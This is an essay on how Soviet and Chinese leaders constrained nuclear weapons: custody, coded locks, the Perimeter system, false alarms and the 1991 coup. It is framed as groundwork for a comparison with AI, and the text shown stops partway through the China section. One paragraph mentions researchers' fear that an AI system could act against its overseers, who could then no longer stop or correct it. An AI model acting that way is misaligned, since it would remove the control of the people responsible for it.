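# How authoritarian governments have managed catastrophic technologies, and what this suggests about AI

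## What does a ruler risk by accepting a safety constraint?

A catastrophic technology is one whose misuse or failure could kill on a vast scale. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, a large secret biological weapons programme, and power reactors of the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and now builds some of the world's most capable AI. Communist parties that voters could not remove have governed both countries. Do such rulers accept limits on technologies this dangerous, and if so, whom do the limits bind?

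A safety constraint is any rule, device or institution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by limiting what someone can do with a technology, such as a lock on a warhead or a reactor regulator. Safety constraints take money and time under any government. They may also weaken an authoritarian ruler's hold on power, and rulers who lose power often lose their freedom or their lives. The constraints a ruler can safely accept therefore depend on how he stays in power.

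### Kinds of authoritarian rule

Authoritarian rule (also autocracy, or dictatorship) is government without fair, reasonably competitive elections in which citizens choose their policymakers. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, uses this definition and puts roughly 40 percent of the world's nations under such governments. The definition covers rule by Saudi princes, Argentine generals and Chinese party secretaries, who make decisions in very different ways.

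The usual method of sorting authoritarian regimes comes from Geddes (1999), *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, which classified 163 regimes by who controls access to office and influence over policy in practice, regardless of the constitution. Under single-party rule, a party organisation controls appointments and policy and can, at least in principle, restrain or replace its leader. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and no party or army can check him. (Geddes's remaining type, military rule by a group of officers, matters little for the Soviet Union or China.) Idi Amin of Uganda was an officer and Juan Perón of Argentina founded a party, but Geddes counts both regimes as personalist because neither the army nor the party could decide anything against its leader's wishes.

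These categories fit the Soviet Union and China badly. One party ruled each country for decades, but for part of that time the party could not check Stalin or Mao. Later researchers have mostly dealt with this by treating personalism as a matter of degree. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), used dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate three dimensions (party dominance, military rule and personalism), each of which can rise or fall over time. A country can therefore score high on both party dominance and personalism. CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, removed the personalist category from its dataset of the world's autocracies. Personalism also occurs in democracies, and Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, built an index that tracks it there from 1991 to 2020.

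Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, shows why it helps to measure personal rule on a scale. In Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, written after China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright used an index with eight components to compare him with other strongmen. Xi largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had risen through the party, and he had no armed force loyal to him alone, as Vladimir Putin has in Russia's National Guard. They concluded that he had not yet become a personalist dictator but was moving closer. Shirk (2018) was less hesitant in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, arguing that Xi had taken all the levers of power despite Deng Xiaoping's attempt to make collective leadership permanent after Mao.

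Xi has gone further since. In September 2026 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, expelled two top commanders, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the party and the military. The purge strengthened Xi's hold on the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). Because a party committee issued the expulsions but Xi gained from them, the episode is hard to classify as either type of rule.

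### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik describes two central dangers for a dictator. The more familiar is a popular uprising. It arises from what Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control, in which a few people govern a majority whom they have shut out of power. The other danger comes from the dictator's own allies, and Svolik calls it the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. No dictator commands enough resources to rule alone, so he needs generals, ministers and party bosses, and any of them may turn on him.

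Svolik's figures suggest that a ruler's allies are a much greater threat to him than the public. He counted only authoritarian leaders who were forced from office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process. Of the 303 whose manner of removal he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. This gives a ruler reason to worry most about insiders, who in a nuclear state include the people who guard the weapons.

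What happens to a ruler after he loses power depends on the kind of regime. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) found that 69 percent of ousted personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death immediately after leaving office, against 37 percent in dominant-party regimes (the paper's term for single-party rule). It suggests this is because a personalist ruler leaves behind no strong party or professional army that could protect him or enforce a promise of immunity. For such a ruler, regime survival, meaning the aim of staying in power against coups, rivals, revolt and foreign attack, is nearly a matter of personal survival.

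Svolik argues that dictatorships have no independent authority that can enforce an agreement between the ruler and his allies, and that violence is always available as a last resort. Only the allies' threat to replace the ruler effectively deters him from grabbing more power. Party committees help somewhat, because regular meetings under fixed rules make a power grab easier to notice, but noticing it doesn't stop it. In China, formal collective leadership held under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were each first among equals and faced evenly balanced coalitions. It did not constrain Mao or Deng, whose personal following no colleague could match.

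Suppose a government requires two leaders to approve any nuclear launch. By Svolik's logic, the rule constrains the senior leader only if the junior one can refuse without being dismissed.

### What fear does to information

A dictator who rules by fear cannot tell whether people adore him or are only obeying an order to adore him. *The Dictator's Dilemma*, by the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998), illustrates this dilemma with the emperor Nero. Greek cities sent Nero every available prize for playing the lyre, and when he invited their delegates to dinner, some begged him to sing and applauded wildly. He concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. The harsher a dictator is, the less anyone will risk displeasing him, so the less he knows and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

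Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the idea into a small model. A popular ruler always receives public applause. An unpopular one receives it with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people clap. If *p* is the chance that the ruler was popular to begin with, then after hearing applause the chance is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

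If a ruler starts with *p* at 0.4, applause in a mild regime where *q* is 0.1 raises it to 0.87, which is informative. In a harsh regime where *q* is 0.9, applause raises it only to 0.43, so he learns almost nothing.

Gehlbach and colleagues think this problem affects some dictators more than others. Repression also makes it easier to send out the security forces, so a very repressive ruler sends them out whether or not there is a threat. A moderately repressive ruler may hold them back, gambling that the cheering is sincere. They give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader, who lost this gamble. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd assembled for him in Bucharest, was jeered, and was executed four days later.

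All of this concerns political loyalty, but it plausibly extends to safety. If a plant director expects punishment for bad news, he will send good news whatever the state of the plant, and his report will be about as uninformative as the applause. Wintrobe's argument does not establish this, however, and only the history of particular weapons and reactors can. Distrust is also harder to act on when it concerns safety. A ruler who distrusts applause can put police on the streets anyway, but one who distrusts all his safety reports doesn't know which plant to repair. About the best he can do is take blanket precautions, such as locking every warhead regardless of what the generals say about their men.

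### Three kinds of constraint

Everything so far suggests that "does he accept safety constraints?" is too blunt a question, since constraints differ in whom they limit.

A constraint on subordinates limits officers, engineers or companies but leaves the ruler free. A constraint on the ruler limits the top leadership itself. Disclosure to outsiders means giving facts about a hazard to people beyond the government's control, as a restaurant does when it posts its hygiene score. The score doesn't restrict the cook, but customers can eat elsewhere. Some arrangements fit two of these categories. Foreign inspectors at a weapons plant, for example, restrict what the leadership can do there and also tell people abroad what they see.

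The political risk depends on the kind of constraint. A constraint on subordinates can strengthen a ruler, because a lock that stops a confused lieutenant from firing a missile will also stop a mutinous general. A constraint on the ruler gives someone else a veto, which makes that person a possible rival. Disclosure reveals the government's blunders, weaknesses or treaty violations to the population, ambitious colleagues and foreign enemies. A leadership that cares only about staying in power might therefore accept many safety constraints but refuse nearly all of those that apply to itself.

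### Negative and positive control

A government wants two kinds of control over its nuclear weapons. Negative control measures ensure that a weapon is never used by accident or without authority, while positive control measures ensure that it is used when the leadership orders it. Hayes (2021), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, points out that the two kinds of measures may work against each other.

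Suppose a missile will not fire until its crew receives a code from the capital. The code protects against a rogue crew, but an enemy who destroys the leaders or their communication lines can then keep the missile from firing. The government can guard against this by giving field commanders the codes in advance, but then it has to trust those commanders. Storing warheads in a separate building makes them harder to steal or fire by mistake, but also slower to use. Some improvements avoid this trade-off. A sturdier radio link that also proves an order is genuine helps prevent unauthorized launches and makes it more likely that real orders get through.

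How a ruler who wants to stay in power sets up his arsenal depends on what he fears most. If he mainly fears a coup, he will want tight locks on his weapons. If he mainly fears a surprise attack from abroad, he will want weapons that work even after he is dead, because an enemy who knows this is less likely to attack.

### What the cases can test

A ruler who fears losing control of a technology can be expected to favour safeguards on it, while one who fears exposure can be expected to hide its hazards. The same ruler may have both fears, and so lock up his warheads but suppress a report on his reactors. These motives conflict when a safeguard works only if people know about the danger. Operators cannot avoid a fault they have not been told about, but each person told adds to the risk that someone will reveal it.

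Some also argue that a party can restrain its leader where a personalist system cannot. Good Authority reports that personalist dictatorships are the autocracies most likely to invest in nuclear weapons or fight democracies, which offers some indirect support, though neither is the same as neglecting safety. But a ruling party's many members have careers to protect, and they may agree to keep a hazard quiet. If so, the Soviet Union could have hidden dangers as thoroughly under a committee as it did under Stalin.

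Motive will be the hardest thing to establish. Elected presidents also want to prevent unauthorised launches, so a lock on a warhead is poor evidence that a ruler was trying to protect the regime. Better evidence would come from measures that would have reduced the danger but required leaders to give up some power or secrecy. If leaders rejected those measures while accepting others that were just as expensive, regime survival becomes a much more plausible explanation.

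AI belongs in this comparison because China is a leading builder of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many researchers fear that such models could help someone kill people on a vast scale. They also fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and those people cannot stop or correct it. A ruler has his own reasons to fear losing control of an AI system.

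| Case | Country | Dates | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Soviet Union | 1949–1991 | Stalin to Gorbachev |
| Nuclear command | China | 1964–present | Mao to Xi |
| Banned biological weapons programme | Soviet Union, then Russia | 1973–1992 | Brezhnev to Yeltsin |
| Chernobyl accident | Soviet Union | April 1986 | Gorbachev |
| Changes after Chernobyl | Soviet Union | 1986–1991 | Gorbachev |
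| Generative AI rules | China | 2023–present | Xi |

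## Why did Soviet leaders lock up their own nuclear weapons?

For about ten years after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the armed forces did not keep their own nuclear weapons. The industry that built the weapons also stored and assembled them, and would have delivered them to the troops. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, attributes this largely to engineering. The early weapons were stored as components, and only specialist crews could assemble them. Releasing one to the military apparently took a joint decision by political and military leaders. Control was central from the start, but at first this did not require anyone to be especially cautious.

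Podvig, who has studied Russia's nuclear forces for decades, says hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents have surfaced, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The evidence on launch procedures is similarly limited, and accounts of them conflict on some important points.

### Who held the warheads

In 1958 the government gave custody of its nuclear weapons to a new branch of the Ministry of Defence, the 12th Main Directorate, which still has it. At first the routine barely changed. Bombers were kept unloaded, and early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. If an order came, the Directorate's troops would take the warheads out of storage, drive them to an agreed point and fit them. The navy was an exception, because a ship's crew took custody of its nuclear torpedoes and missiles once they were on board.

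Missile silos ended this separation for the most powerful weapons. In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union deployed intercontinental missiles that could stay ready to fire for long periods. Once a missile was in its silo, the Directorate's specialists installed the warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew. Tactical weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, mostly stayed in storage.

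There is little evidence that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, held the warheads, although the Soviet record might lead one to expect it. In Podvig's history, custody passed directly from industry to the Ministry of Defence. A 1963 CIA report passed on a source's claim that the army's artillery directorate stored warheads and that a general there coordinated site security with the KGB. This doesn't fit neatly with the 12th Directorate's role, but it doesn't give the KGB custody either. The KGB did provide secure communications for the nuclear forces, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (1995), a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and that job turned out to matter more than guarding the warheads would have.

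### Codes and custodians

A permissive action link, which Soviet engineers called a blocking device, is a coded switch that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming, or a missile from launching, until someone enters the right code. Early Soviet weapons had no such switch. An order to use them carried a code, which the unit compared with one that the General Staff, the military's central planning body, had sent in advance. The crew could confirm that an order was genuine, but they could also use the weapon without an order, because it worked without the code.

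Later blocking devices closed that gap. According to a description that SIPRI quotes, a crew needed a 12-digit key from the top leadership to launch an intercontinental missile. The crew had three tries, with a few seconds between them, before the equipment locked them out. If they entered the codes correctly but then waited too long, the missiles locked again. At least three people in a launch control centre had to act together, and any attempt at an unauthorised launch automatically alerted a command post near Moscow, which could disable the missiles.

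The locks probably did not protect all Soviet weapons equally. SIPRI reports a belief that every type of strategic weapon had such locks, including missiles on submarines. But Bruno Tertrais, in the introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), writes that Soviet submarine commanders could technically fire without outside input until the early 1990s. A Russian source cited by SIPRI says old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical locks or none at all. Guarded storage buildings were the main safeguard for those warheads.

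The Soviet government also divided control of its nuclear weapons between two groups. *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R.* (Blair, 1992) describes one chain of command that looked after the warheads and another that commanded the units that would fire them. If either group had mutinied alone, it would have lacked the warheads or the missiles it needed for a nuclear launch. Missiles in silos already had warheads fitted, so they were protected by electronic locks instead of separate custody. Higher headquarters could also monitor their subordinate units closely and disable their launchers remotely.

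Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, judged the Soviet safeguards stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. He relied heavily on interviews with former officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who had some reason to make their old service look dependable. Still, his judgement fits the devices described above, nearly all of which constrain subordinates. A ruler who feared a coup would want them as much as one who feared an accident.

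### From alarm to launch order

In the late 1960s, rival missile design bureaus argued for different nuclear strategies in a quarrel that insiders called the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending a deep second strike, which meant absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. The commission rejected launch on warning, which meant firing missiles when sensors reported an attack, before any enemy warhead had exploded.

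Podvig gives two main reasons. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so Soviet leaders could wait out an attack and still retaliate. The Soviet Union also had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have learned of an attack too late to consider how to respond.

The engineers who built the command system for this strategy aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig's source is a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes. The target is good evidence that the designers took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that they succeeded, since nobody can check such a small probability from experience.

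As Podvig reconstructs it, a launch would have gone like this:

1. Radars or satellites report missiles in flight. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces assess the report, though a signal of a massive launch may go to the General Staff automatically.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff uses a secure network called Kavkaz to set up a conference call. It probably has to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party (later the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
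3. If they agree, they use their Cheget terminals, the portable "nuclear suitcases", to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment is physically unable to carry a launch order, and this command connects it.
4. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders may then issue a launch order. They may also decide not to, and Podvig thinks they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

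The preliminary command lets frightened leaders prepare for retaliation within minutes without starting a war, which eases the conflict between negative and positive control. Soviet leaders could tolerate waiting because the retaliation they planned was fairly modest. Podvig cites a Soviet document based on the assumption that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

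Not everyone agrees that the Soviet Union planned to wait until an attack landed before launching. For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) interviewed retired Soviet officers and officials and found extensive preparations for launch on tactical warning as well as for pure retaliation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, also lists launch on warning among the main Soviet options.

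Some of the confusion comes from translation. Western writers often used "launch on warning" for a Russian term, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, that meant firing while an attack was under way but after its first warheads had landed. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union spent heavily on that option, hardening its missiles so that they could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, but he denies that Soviet leaders relied on one.

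It is less clear whether this procedure bound the General Secretary himself. Podvig thinks it almost certain that he could not order a launch alone, but adds that there is no reliable information about who had to be on the call. *The Structure and Operations* says the launch codes could go out only after the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. A first strike would come without that signal, so staff at the central command post would have to create one by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. SIPRI describes a different mechanism, in which a device combined code halves from the president and the defence minister and then added a third input from the chief of the General Staff. But Tertrais reports that, for Russia's version of the system, most informed sources believe any one of the three can launch.

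If the shared authority was real, it constrained the ruler, but it protected much better against a leader's panic than against a first strike he had planned. A defence minister owed his post to the party leadership, so a General Secretary planning a strike over several months could have replaced him with someone more compliant, but not in the few minutes after an alarm.

### Perimeter

A government that plans to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating risks losing the people who would give the order. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, a backup system that sends launch orders by rocket. Its command missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They broadcast the launch order and codes to the missile fields during a flight of 20 to 50 minutes, and silo missiles can then launch without any action by their crews. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a post about the system,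 begins with two Soviet launches on 13 November 1984. A missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan.

Perimeter has a reputation as a doomsday machine that would retaliate with nobody alive to order it, and its designers did consider something close to this. Under the original plan, according to *The Structure and Operations*, a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on, and it would launch by itself unless an order to stop arrived in time. The Soviet government rejected this automatic mode because the stop order might fail.

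A document from 1985 supports this. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the military industry department of the party's Central Committee, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published the passage. Belyakov would hardly have complained of neglect if the machine had already existed. He wanted leaders to activate it in a crisis and to notify the enemy that they had done so, which makes sense, since a secret doomsday machine deters nobody. (North Korea has since put automatic retaliation into its nuclear law.)

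SIPRI notes that in 1993 Blair described Russian retaliation as automatic once leaders had switched the system to that mode. Podvig, however, says the Soviet system never worked this way, and that an officer at a reserve command post would still have had to judge the situation. That officer could act only if the preliminary command had gone out, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and contact with both the leadership and the General Staff had failed. It is unknown how much freedom he would then have had.

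People who worked on Perimeter later described it as a safety device. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel, told *Wired* that it let leaders wait out a doubtful alarm and so avoid "a tragic mistake" (Thompson, 2009). A colleague of his said the aim was to cool down "hotheads" in Moscow (quoted in WarfareSims, *Perimeter, again*). They may well remember their own work kindly, but their argument is sound as far as it goes, because a leader who is sure of retaliation after his death has less reason to launch quickly.

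### False alarms

The early-warning system was unreliable, so the people using it had to be patient. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, while showing it to a senior party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The exercise data, which showed a missile attack from China, went out as a real alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer processed an American missile trajectory, which had been stored for calibration, as a real attack. Nobody began the launch procedure on either occasion.

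An earlier mishap tested obedience more directly. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. About thirty centres received it, and only one, at division level, obeyed. According to Podvig, who draws on Yarynich, the others recognised the order as a mistake and did nothing. This is reassuring about negative control, but it must have been less so to anyone responsible for positive control, since nearly all the recipients had ignored an order that reached them through the proper system.

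*The Man Who Saved the World*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, briefly tells the popular version of a famous case. In this version, the officer Stanislav Petrov received word of an American missile launch on the night of 26 September 1983. Despite protocol and pressure to act fast, he followed his gut feeling and reported a false alarm, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

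Podvig does not dispute that Petrov made the right decision. A computer had reported one launch, then several. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's visual picture showed no missiles. Petrov reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, that the Americans would not start a war with a few missiles, and that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only in December 1982, was still unreliable. A commission that reported to the defence minister later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

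Podvig disputes the idea that Petrov prevented a missile launch. The alarm had apparently already gone up the chain automatically, and the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would each have looked at it. Even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions that would never have come. This assumes that senior commanders would have followed the procedure in a crisis, which nobody can now prove. But alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and those in 1978 and 1979 led to no move to launch, so Podvig's account is more convincing.

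Soviet officers used the warning system safely partly because they did not trust it. A more reliable system would have given Petrov less reason to doubt it.

The false alarm of January 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, shows how such stories become exaggerated. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said the next day that he had used his Cheget. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the chapter on Soviet and Russian weapons in Sokolski and Tertrais, accepts Yeltsin's account. Podvig doubts it, because no disinterested source confirms that the terminals were active that day and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. No account describes him sending the preliminary command.

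### Accidents

In 1967 two UR-100 missiles exploded in their silos. According to an official account, these were the only such events. Crews later installed a warhead only after its missile was in the silo and fueled, which left fewer occasions to damage an armed missile.

The navy had a worse record, losing three nuclear-armed submarines at sea with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. In September 1977, a crew in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, punctured a missile's fuel tanks while loading it into a submarine. The missile burned and then exploded, and its warhead fell into the water, but the navy recovered the warhead undamaged. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, and Podvig (2014) takes the record as proof that detonating a warhead by accident is quite difficult.

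There are no known accidents with tactical weapons. Podvig credits the strict separation of nuclear work from the rest of the armed forces, though he allows that some incidents may have gone unreported. The recorded accidents happened to weapons that the military had mounted on missiles or sent to sea to keep them ready. The leadership accepted the lower readiness that came with negative control in most places, but it continued submarine patrols despite the accidents because retaliation after a surprise attack depended on having armed boats at sea.

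Podvig also can't tell whether the Soviet military learned from any of this. Secrecy limited communication between parts of the nuclear complex, so a lesson learned in one part may never have reached the others.

### Whom were the locks meant to stop?

Fear of accidents explains some of these measures, such as the new silo procedures. It explains three others less well, because a government that cared only moderately about safety might also have taken them. Leaving bombers empty in peacetime was only a small disadvantage, since Soviet planners expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to load the bombers and fetch warheads. Early weapons had to be stored in pieces for technical reasons, and geography was a major reason for the decision to wait for explosions.

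The locking devices protected the high command against regiments using nuclear weapons without its permission. In 1958 the government moved the warheads from industry to the Ministry of Defence, and the General Staff held the codes that unlocked the strategic missiles. Leaders who mainly feared that their generals would turn on them are unlikely to have given them this control. Storage sites in East Germany were low-profile and blended into their surroundings, and SIPRI infers that the Soviet military worried more about the enemy finding these sites than about terrorists at home.

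The remaining explanation is that Soviet leaders feared what one man at the top could do. Blair reports that Soviet designers believed safeguards should be stricter at higher levels of command. A rogue leader could fire all the weapons, while a rogue colonel might fire only one. Blair connects this principle with a preference for collective decisions and central control in Russian political culture. The timing also fits a narrower explanation. The design work began in the late 1960s, a few years after senior party figures had removed Nikita Khrushchev from power, and under a leadership that made a point of being collective. Its members had good reason not to give Leonid Brezhnev, or whoever followed him, the means to start a war on his own.

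If so, a constraint on the ruler can help the regime survive. It gives some of the leader's power to the rest of the ruling group, who may be strong enough under single-party rule to insist on it. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Podvig shows that engineers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision, but no known record shows Politburo members demanding the arrangement they got. Stalin's rule is not much help as a comparison, because he died in 1953, when the weapons still needed specialists to assemble them and the question of a second key had not come up.

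Soviet leaders passed up one safety measure that would not have weakened their power at home. They never tried to explain to the United States that their forces would wait for explosions before firing, even though American officials suspected them of seeking a first-strike capability. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have worked, since the Americans were considerably sceptical of the 1982 Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Any government may also be reluctant to describe its command system to an enemy, so the Soviet leaders' silence is weak evidence about their motives.

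### Revolt and coup, 1990–1991

The first political test of the locks came in January 1990, when nationalists reportedly tried to seize tactical nuclear weapons near Baku during violent unrest in Azerbaijan. One participant told an interviewer that civilians had blocked a runway to stop bombers from flying warheads out, and that the lead captain had scattered the crowd by firing his aircraft's cannon into the concrete. Sokov cautions that the witness was anonymous and that other details are uncertain.

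Moscow responded by pulling tactical weapons out of almost all the non-Russian republics, probably by the spring of 1991. Because the withdrawal was rushed, record-keeping suffered and some depots ended up with more warheads than their safety limits allowed. Strategic weapons stayed where they were, and 3,429 strategic warheads were outside Russia when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*.

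The more serious test came from inside the leadership on 18 August 1991, when a group that included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. The KGB cut his communications at 4:32 p.m. The officers who carried his Cheget could no longer reach the command system, and the next day Yazov had them and the Cheget flown to Moscow. Sokov estimates that Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours.

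If the system lost contact with the president's terminal, authority passed to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing him. The plotters triggered this transfer by cutting his telephone lines. Sokov concludes that they could raise the alert level and, if the early-warning system registered an attack, order a retaliatory launch. It is unclear whether they could have launched without an attack.

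They did raise the alert for several hours on 19 August. A submarine commander later said all the strategic submarines of the Northern Fleet had received the order. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, said troops had loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft for the first time he could remember. The commander of the air force, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but could not block the order, which bypassed him.

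According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*, General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, told an Italian newspaper that he had been in complete control throughout and had shut the politicians out of the system. There were three sets of codes so that no one person would hold them all, but SIPRI thinks he may have held all three for a day or two.

Blair counts the episode as a qualified success because the system kept strict negative control even in a degraded state. Sokov is struck by how easily the system changed hands, since he thinks three men were enough to take it from the president. The two judgements are compatible. No weapon went missing and nobody fired one, but a design that guarded against a single reckless leader gave little protection against several officials acting together. Blair himself says that no safeguard can reliably stop wide collusion at the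 very top. The danger also came from the ruler's own allies, as Svolik's count of fallen dictators would suggest. The KGB was decisive without having custody of any warheads, because it controlled Gorbachev's guards and telephones.

The reforms Soviet and Russian leaders made afterwards are better evidence of a regime-survival motive than any of the locks, because they made the president safer from his security services and did little to make a launch less likely. In September 1991 the KGB lost responsibility for the leader's bodyguards. In December Yeltsin moved government communications from the KGB to an agency that reported to him. The launch system stayed the same, as far as Sokov knows. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian expert on nuclear policy, later proposed giving the chief of the General Staff's terminal to the prime minister, so that a second civilian would be in the chain, but the proposal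 was not adopted.

### What Russia kept and what it changed

Strict procedures do not help much if the equipment that enforces them is failing, and for a time Russia could not afford to maintain the system it inherited. Blair (1997), drawing on CIA reports, described utility managers who cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and thieves who targeted communications cables for their copper. Worse, computers and other critical electronics sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason.

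The rule about waiting has also become less certain. In 2015 Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, argued that the Russian and American presidents should jointly give up launch on warning. He saw no reason to think that either country had dropped the option (Dvorkin 2015, *Stabilizing Decisions*). Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine put the option in writing, reserving the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons, which could include aircraft and cruise missiles, and does not explicitly require that the attack be nuclear.

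Podvig suspects that the doctrine may be meant partly to keep enemies uncertain. The geography that made waiting sensible in the 1970s has not changed, and he thinks the basic procedure may not have changed either. If Russia moves to launch on warning, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would become considerably more dangerous, because Russia would not wait for an explosion to confirm an attack before launching.

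## Why has China stored warheads apart from missiles?

In October 1966 China fired a Dongfeng-2 missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. The missile took off in Gansu province and flew over populated areas, and its 12-kiloton warhead exploded in western Xinjiang as planned. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear weapons programme, later wrote that if the warhead had exploded early or come down in the wrong place, the consequences would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

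In peacetime, China has kept most of its warheads in tunnels under a mountain in the central province of Shaanxi, while the missiles stay with brigades elsewhere. The Soviet Union stopped storing warheads apart from its most powerful missiles in the late 1960s, when it put those missiles in silos. China continued the practice for about another half-century.

The evidence about China is even thinner than the evidence about the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019) is the fullest account of the system, and it draws on textbooks for officers, official histories and military newspapers. These sources describe the organisation fairly well, but they contain little about the technical safeguards and nothing about the legal rules. Researchers must mostly infer the leaders' motives.

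### Nuclear sites in the Cultural Revolution

Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966. He called on young people known as Red Guards, and on radical factions in industry, to drive out "revisionists". Mark Stokes, in his chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais, thinks Mao wanted to silence his critics and rebuild his power after his economic policies failed.

Stokes links the 1966 missile test to this upheaval. He writes that radical calls to speed up the weapons programme inspired the new missile force, the Second Artillery, to carry out the test, which some people took for an unauthorised launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, a blog post from an American advocacy group, rejects this account, apparently in response to Stokes's chapter. It cites Chinese histories in which preparations began after a Central Military Commission meeting in early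 1966.

That was before the Cultural Revolution started, so Red Guards probably did not cause the test. The Commission is the party body that commands the armed forces. If it approved the flight, the danger came from the top leadership, which is more worrying in one respect because no control over junior officers would have prevented it.

The threats to nuclear sites are less open to dispute. In September 1966 engineers at the 221 Factory, the centre of nuclear weapons research, split into rival factions. The factory was in Qinghai province, as was China's first warhead store. In January 1967 a group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, tried to occupy nuclear facilities by force, and Nie ordered troops to stop them. In February Wang Enmao, the commander of the Xinjiang Military Region, threatened to seize the Lop Nur test site unless Mao restrained the Red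 Guards. On 23 February soldiers in Qinghai's capital stormed a newspaper building occupied by radicals, including a faction from the factory, and killed 169 civilians.

On 5 March Premier Zhou Enlai imposed martial law in Qinghai and sent the army to take over the factory. Three months later the province was calm enough for China to go ahead with its first hydrogen bomb test.

No account describes any of these groups obtaining a weapon. But the people who threatened the sites had ties to the regime. Wang was a senior general, a member of Mao's family led the Harbin group, and the Red Guards were answering Mao's own appeal. Fences and sentries offer little protection against people who can plausibly claim to act for the head of the party.

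### A separate chain of command

In 1967 the Commission issued regulations that put the missile force's development, deployment, movements and operations under its direct control. The Commission commanded the rest of the armed forces through the Military Regions, whose commanders ran the troops in their own regions. The missile force got its own chain of command, which ran from the Commission through the Second Artillery's headquarters and a missile base to a battalion. A regional commander such as Wang therefore had no authority over the missiles in his area.

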